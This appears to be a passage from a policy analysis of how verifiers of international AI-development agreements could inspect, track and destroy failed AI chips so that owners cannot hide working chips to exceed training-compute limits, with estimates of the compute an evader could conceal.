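Test quality matters much less if the verifier keeps the chips. An owner that hands over a working chip loses it, whether or not the inspector notices that it works. The owner would also gain nothing by damaging a chip in a way it could repair later. The verifier could then accept working chips without penalizing the owner, which would protect honest owners whose chips had intermittent faults.

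Swapping is the hardest problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that basic serial numbers are not secure against a determined adversary. It suggests identifying each chip by a secret key or by tiny manufacturing differences unique to it, and estimates that this would take one to three years to develop. Many dead chips couldn't respond to these checks, so the verifier might also need a physical record of each chip, made while it still worked.

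In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say smugglers showed inspectors replica servers. Because of that case, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that inspectors examine labels and serial-number stickers for tampering, check that the equipment works, and compare the credentials of the people they meet with a list submitted in advance. The credentials check is included because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Checking that equipment works doesn't help with a chip that is supposed to be dead, so inspectors have to rely more on the other checks.

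Advance notice would make swapping easier. A sample of 71 chips would include only two or three of the 300 hidden ones on average, so an owner with weeks to respond would need only that many substitutes. If the owner had to hand over all 9,300 chips, it would need 300 substitutes. The verifier could also have failed chips sealed as soon as the owner reported them, before anyone knew which ones it would inspect.

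### Custody from failure to destruction

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most specific rules for failed chips. It would count broken chips as working until their destruction is certified, and it would forbid parties to destroy any chip without oversight. The treaty's technical body would approve the method of destruction and receive a certificate each time. Nobody could salvage or resell parts without permission. Moving a chip would require 14 days' notice and approval, and inspectors could watch the move.

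The draft leaves the methods of destruction to an annex and gives no deadline for handing over a failed chip. A deadline matters because a working chip reported as failed can be used for training until someone collects it. Suppose the verifier accepts a 9% failure rate and the true rate is 3%, so the evader can report 6,000 working chips as failed each year. The table shows the most it could gain if it eventually surrendered all of them.

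| Days from report to collection | Hidden chip-years per year | FLOP per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2.1 × 10²³ |
| 7 | 115 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 | 490 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 90 | 1,480 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |

Few evaders would do this, because surrendering 6,000 H100s would cost them about $150 million and server-level power meters would show that the chips were still running. Without meters, even a week's delay could allow more computation than the strictest training limit, 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft's 90-day register updates are too slow to prevent such a delay, so failures would need a separate and much faster reporting rule.

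Cameras and monitored exits can keep failed chips in place until collection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that all materials enter and leave a data center through jointly monitored points, and rates this as highly feasible within two years. Guards at an exit only need to know whether a chip has permission to leave, not whether it works. The report also proposes aiming cameras at the chips themselves, partly to show that nobody is swapping them for others.

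Baker would also monitor chips in transit, with cameras accompanying the chips and GPS devices on the vehicles. Data centers and storage sites would have to keep each chip for a minimum period before shipping it on. Otherwise, an operator could answer every inspection request by saying the chip had just left. This rule would be particularly useful for failed chips, since their owners have a ready reason to send them away.

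Supervised destruction is safer than Baker's other remedy for the end of a chip's life, which is to store chips until they are obsolete. Storage makes sense if the verifier cares only about the largest training runs, which need ever more computing power. It doesn't suit a fixed compute limit, because 80 working H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year however old they are. At a 3% failure rate, storing the example fleet's failed chips for four years would also create a stockpile of 12,000 chips to guard.

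Another option is to release a replacement only when the old chip is returned, as a manufacturer might under a warranty. The draft treaty would already track every sale of new chips and allow a cap on annual production. Under this rule, an evader could still keep a working chip, but its declared fleet would shrink by one each time it did so. Avellar and Grunewald propose a related check for export controls, in which users must return particular chips at short notice. They rate it as highly effective and relatively invasive.

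### Chips that inspectors can't reach

Some failed chips will be away for repair. If 3,000 chips a year each spent a month with a repairer, about 250 would be away at any time. If all of them were secretly in use, they would supply 250 chip-years of compute a year, or 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Limiting time in transit and inspecting repair shops would each reduce this. Because the draft treaty counts broken chips as working, any shop holding more than 16 H100s would have to be a declared site.

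Failed chips are harder to inspect at military and intelligence sites, where the draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access and would rely more on automated checks. A closed site with 5,000 chips, a true failure rate of 3% and an accepted rate of 9% could falsely report 300 chips a year as failed. These would supply 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the first year. If inspectors can't enter, the operator can send the failed chips out. Shavit suggests bringing chips to a neutral inspection site after removing sensitive parts such as storage drives. This is more practical for failed chips than for working ones, because failed chips are leaving service anyway.

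Outages often end before an inspector could arrive. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large site from an international airport within 12 hours, but a typical reset takes less than two hours. An evader that extended every ordinary reset in the example fleet to 12 hours could increase its hidden compute from 23 to 137 chip-years per year (1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP).

Inspectors who worked at the site could respond in minutes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers a precedent, as it keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant in the country. But on-site inspectors might find only a server that had just restarted, so the verifier would still need power records to learn what the server had been doing.

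### Cost, secrecy and objections

Inspecting a failed chip costs less than inspecting a working one because the failed chip is already out of use. Baker's cost estimate for inspecting working chips assumed that each examination would take 100 chips out of use for a day. If an inspector costs $300,000 a year, which is a guess, the nine needed to check every failure would cost $2.7 million a year. That is roughly 0.1% of the value of the example fleet, which is worth about $2.5 billion at $25,000 per chip.

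At a 3% failure rate, a worldwide stock of 20 million H100s would produce 600,000 failed chips a year. Checking them all would take about 600 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. A global verifier might therefore check a sample of most owners' failed chips and all of those from owners with suspicious losses. Belfield argues that random audits would probably be enough to find evidence of diversion, because a frontier training run needs so many chips. That argument is much weaker under a 10²⁴ FLOP limit, which could be broken with far fewer chips.

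Secrecy is a smaller obstacle to inspecting failed chips than working ones, because an inspector doesn't need to see a running model or enter the server hall, and a chip's working memory loses its contents without power. There is a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh and sometimes X-ray large vehicles leaving former missile factories, but not enter the sites.

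Manufacturers might still object, because inspectors would learn how often each chip model fails, and a high failure rate could reduce sales. Learning these rates would be one of the main benefits of inspection for the verifier, which could then use its own measurements instead of the owner's claims.

Compulsory destruction may draw the strongest objection. If 60% of the example fleet's 3,000 annual failures were repairable, as is reportedly true of NVIDIA's returns, destroying every failed chip would waste repairable chips worth up to $45 million at the price of new ones. Allowing repairs only at monitored sites would preserve much of this value, but the verifier would have to track these chips until they returned to service.

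### If 1% of failed chips cannot be produced

Even careful owners will be unable to present some chips for inspection. A fire might destroy them beyond recognition, or a carrier might lose a shipment. None of the sources measures how often this happens, so the 1% is an assumption. The table shows what an evader could gain if the verifier tolerated that share of missing chips and all of them were secretly used for training.

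| Declared fleet (H100s) | Failure rate | Missing chips per year | FLOP after one year | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3% | 30 | 1.9 × 10²³ | 2.3 years | 7.3 years |
| 100,000 | 9% | 90 | 5.7 × 10²³ | 16 months | 4.2 years |
| 1,000,000 | 3% | 300 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 9 months | 2.3 years |
| 1,000,000 | 9% | 900 | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 5 months | 16 months |

These are upper limits, because genuine losses would use up part of the allowance. If 0.6% of failed chips really were lost, the evader could hide only the other 0.4%.

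With inspections, the evader could hide 30 chips a year in a fleet of 100,000 with a true failure rate of 3%. Without them, it could hide 6,000 if the verifier accepted a 9% failure rate. Inspection would therefore cut the compute from hidden chips in the first year about 200-fold, from 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 1.9 × 10²³. Breaking chips on purpose would no longer help much, since the evader would have to produce 99 dead chips for each one it hid.

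Even with inspections, an evader could still get some compute from missing chips, short outages and collection delays. In the first year, the 30 missing chips would supply 15 chip-years, false resets up to 23, and a one-day delay in collecting 6,000 chips falsely reported as failed another 16. The total of up to 54 chip-years, or 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP, is about two-thirds of the strictest limit on new training runs. An evader that kept this up would pass the limit after about 16 months. This estimate assumes that the verifier also monitors repair shops and receives failed chips from closed sites.

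At the same failure rate, the 1% rule would let the owner of a million chips hide 300 a year. A fixed limit on missing chips for each state would not grow with the fleet, and would also stop a government from combining the allowances of several firms.

The allowance should also depend on the chip model. If the 90 missing chips in the second row were NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips, training in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, they would supply 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the first year instead of 5.7 × 10²³. The limit on further training of existing models allows even fewer missing chips. Thirty missing H100s a year would reach 10²³ FLOP in about nine months, so a verifier enforcing that limit would have to investigate almost every missing chip.
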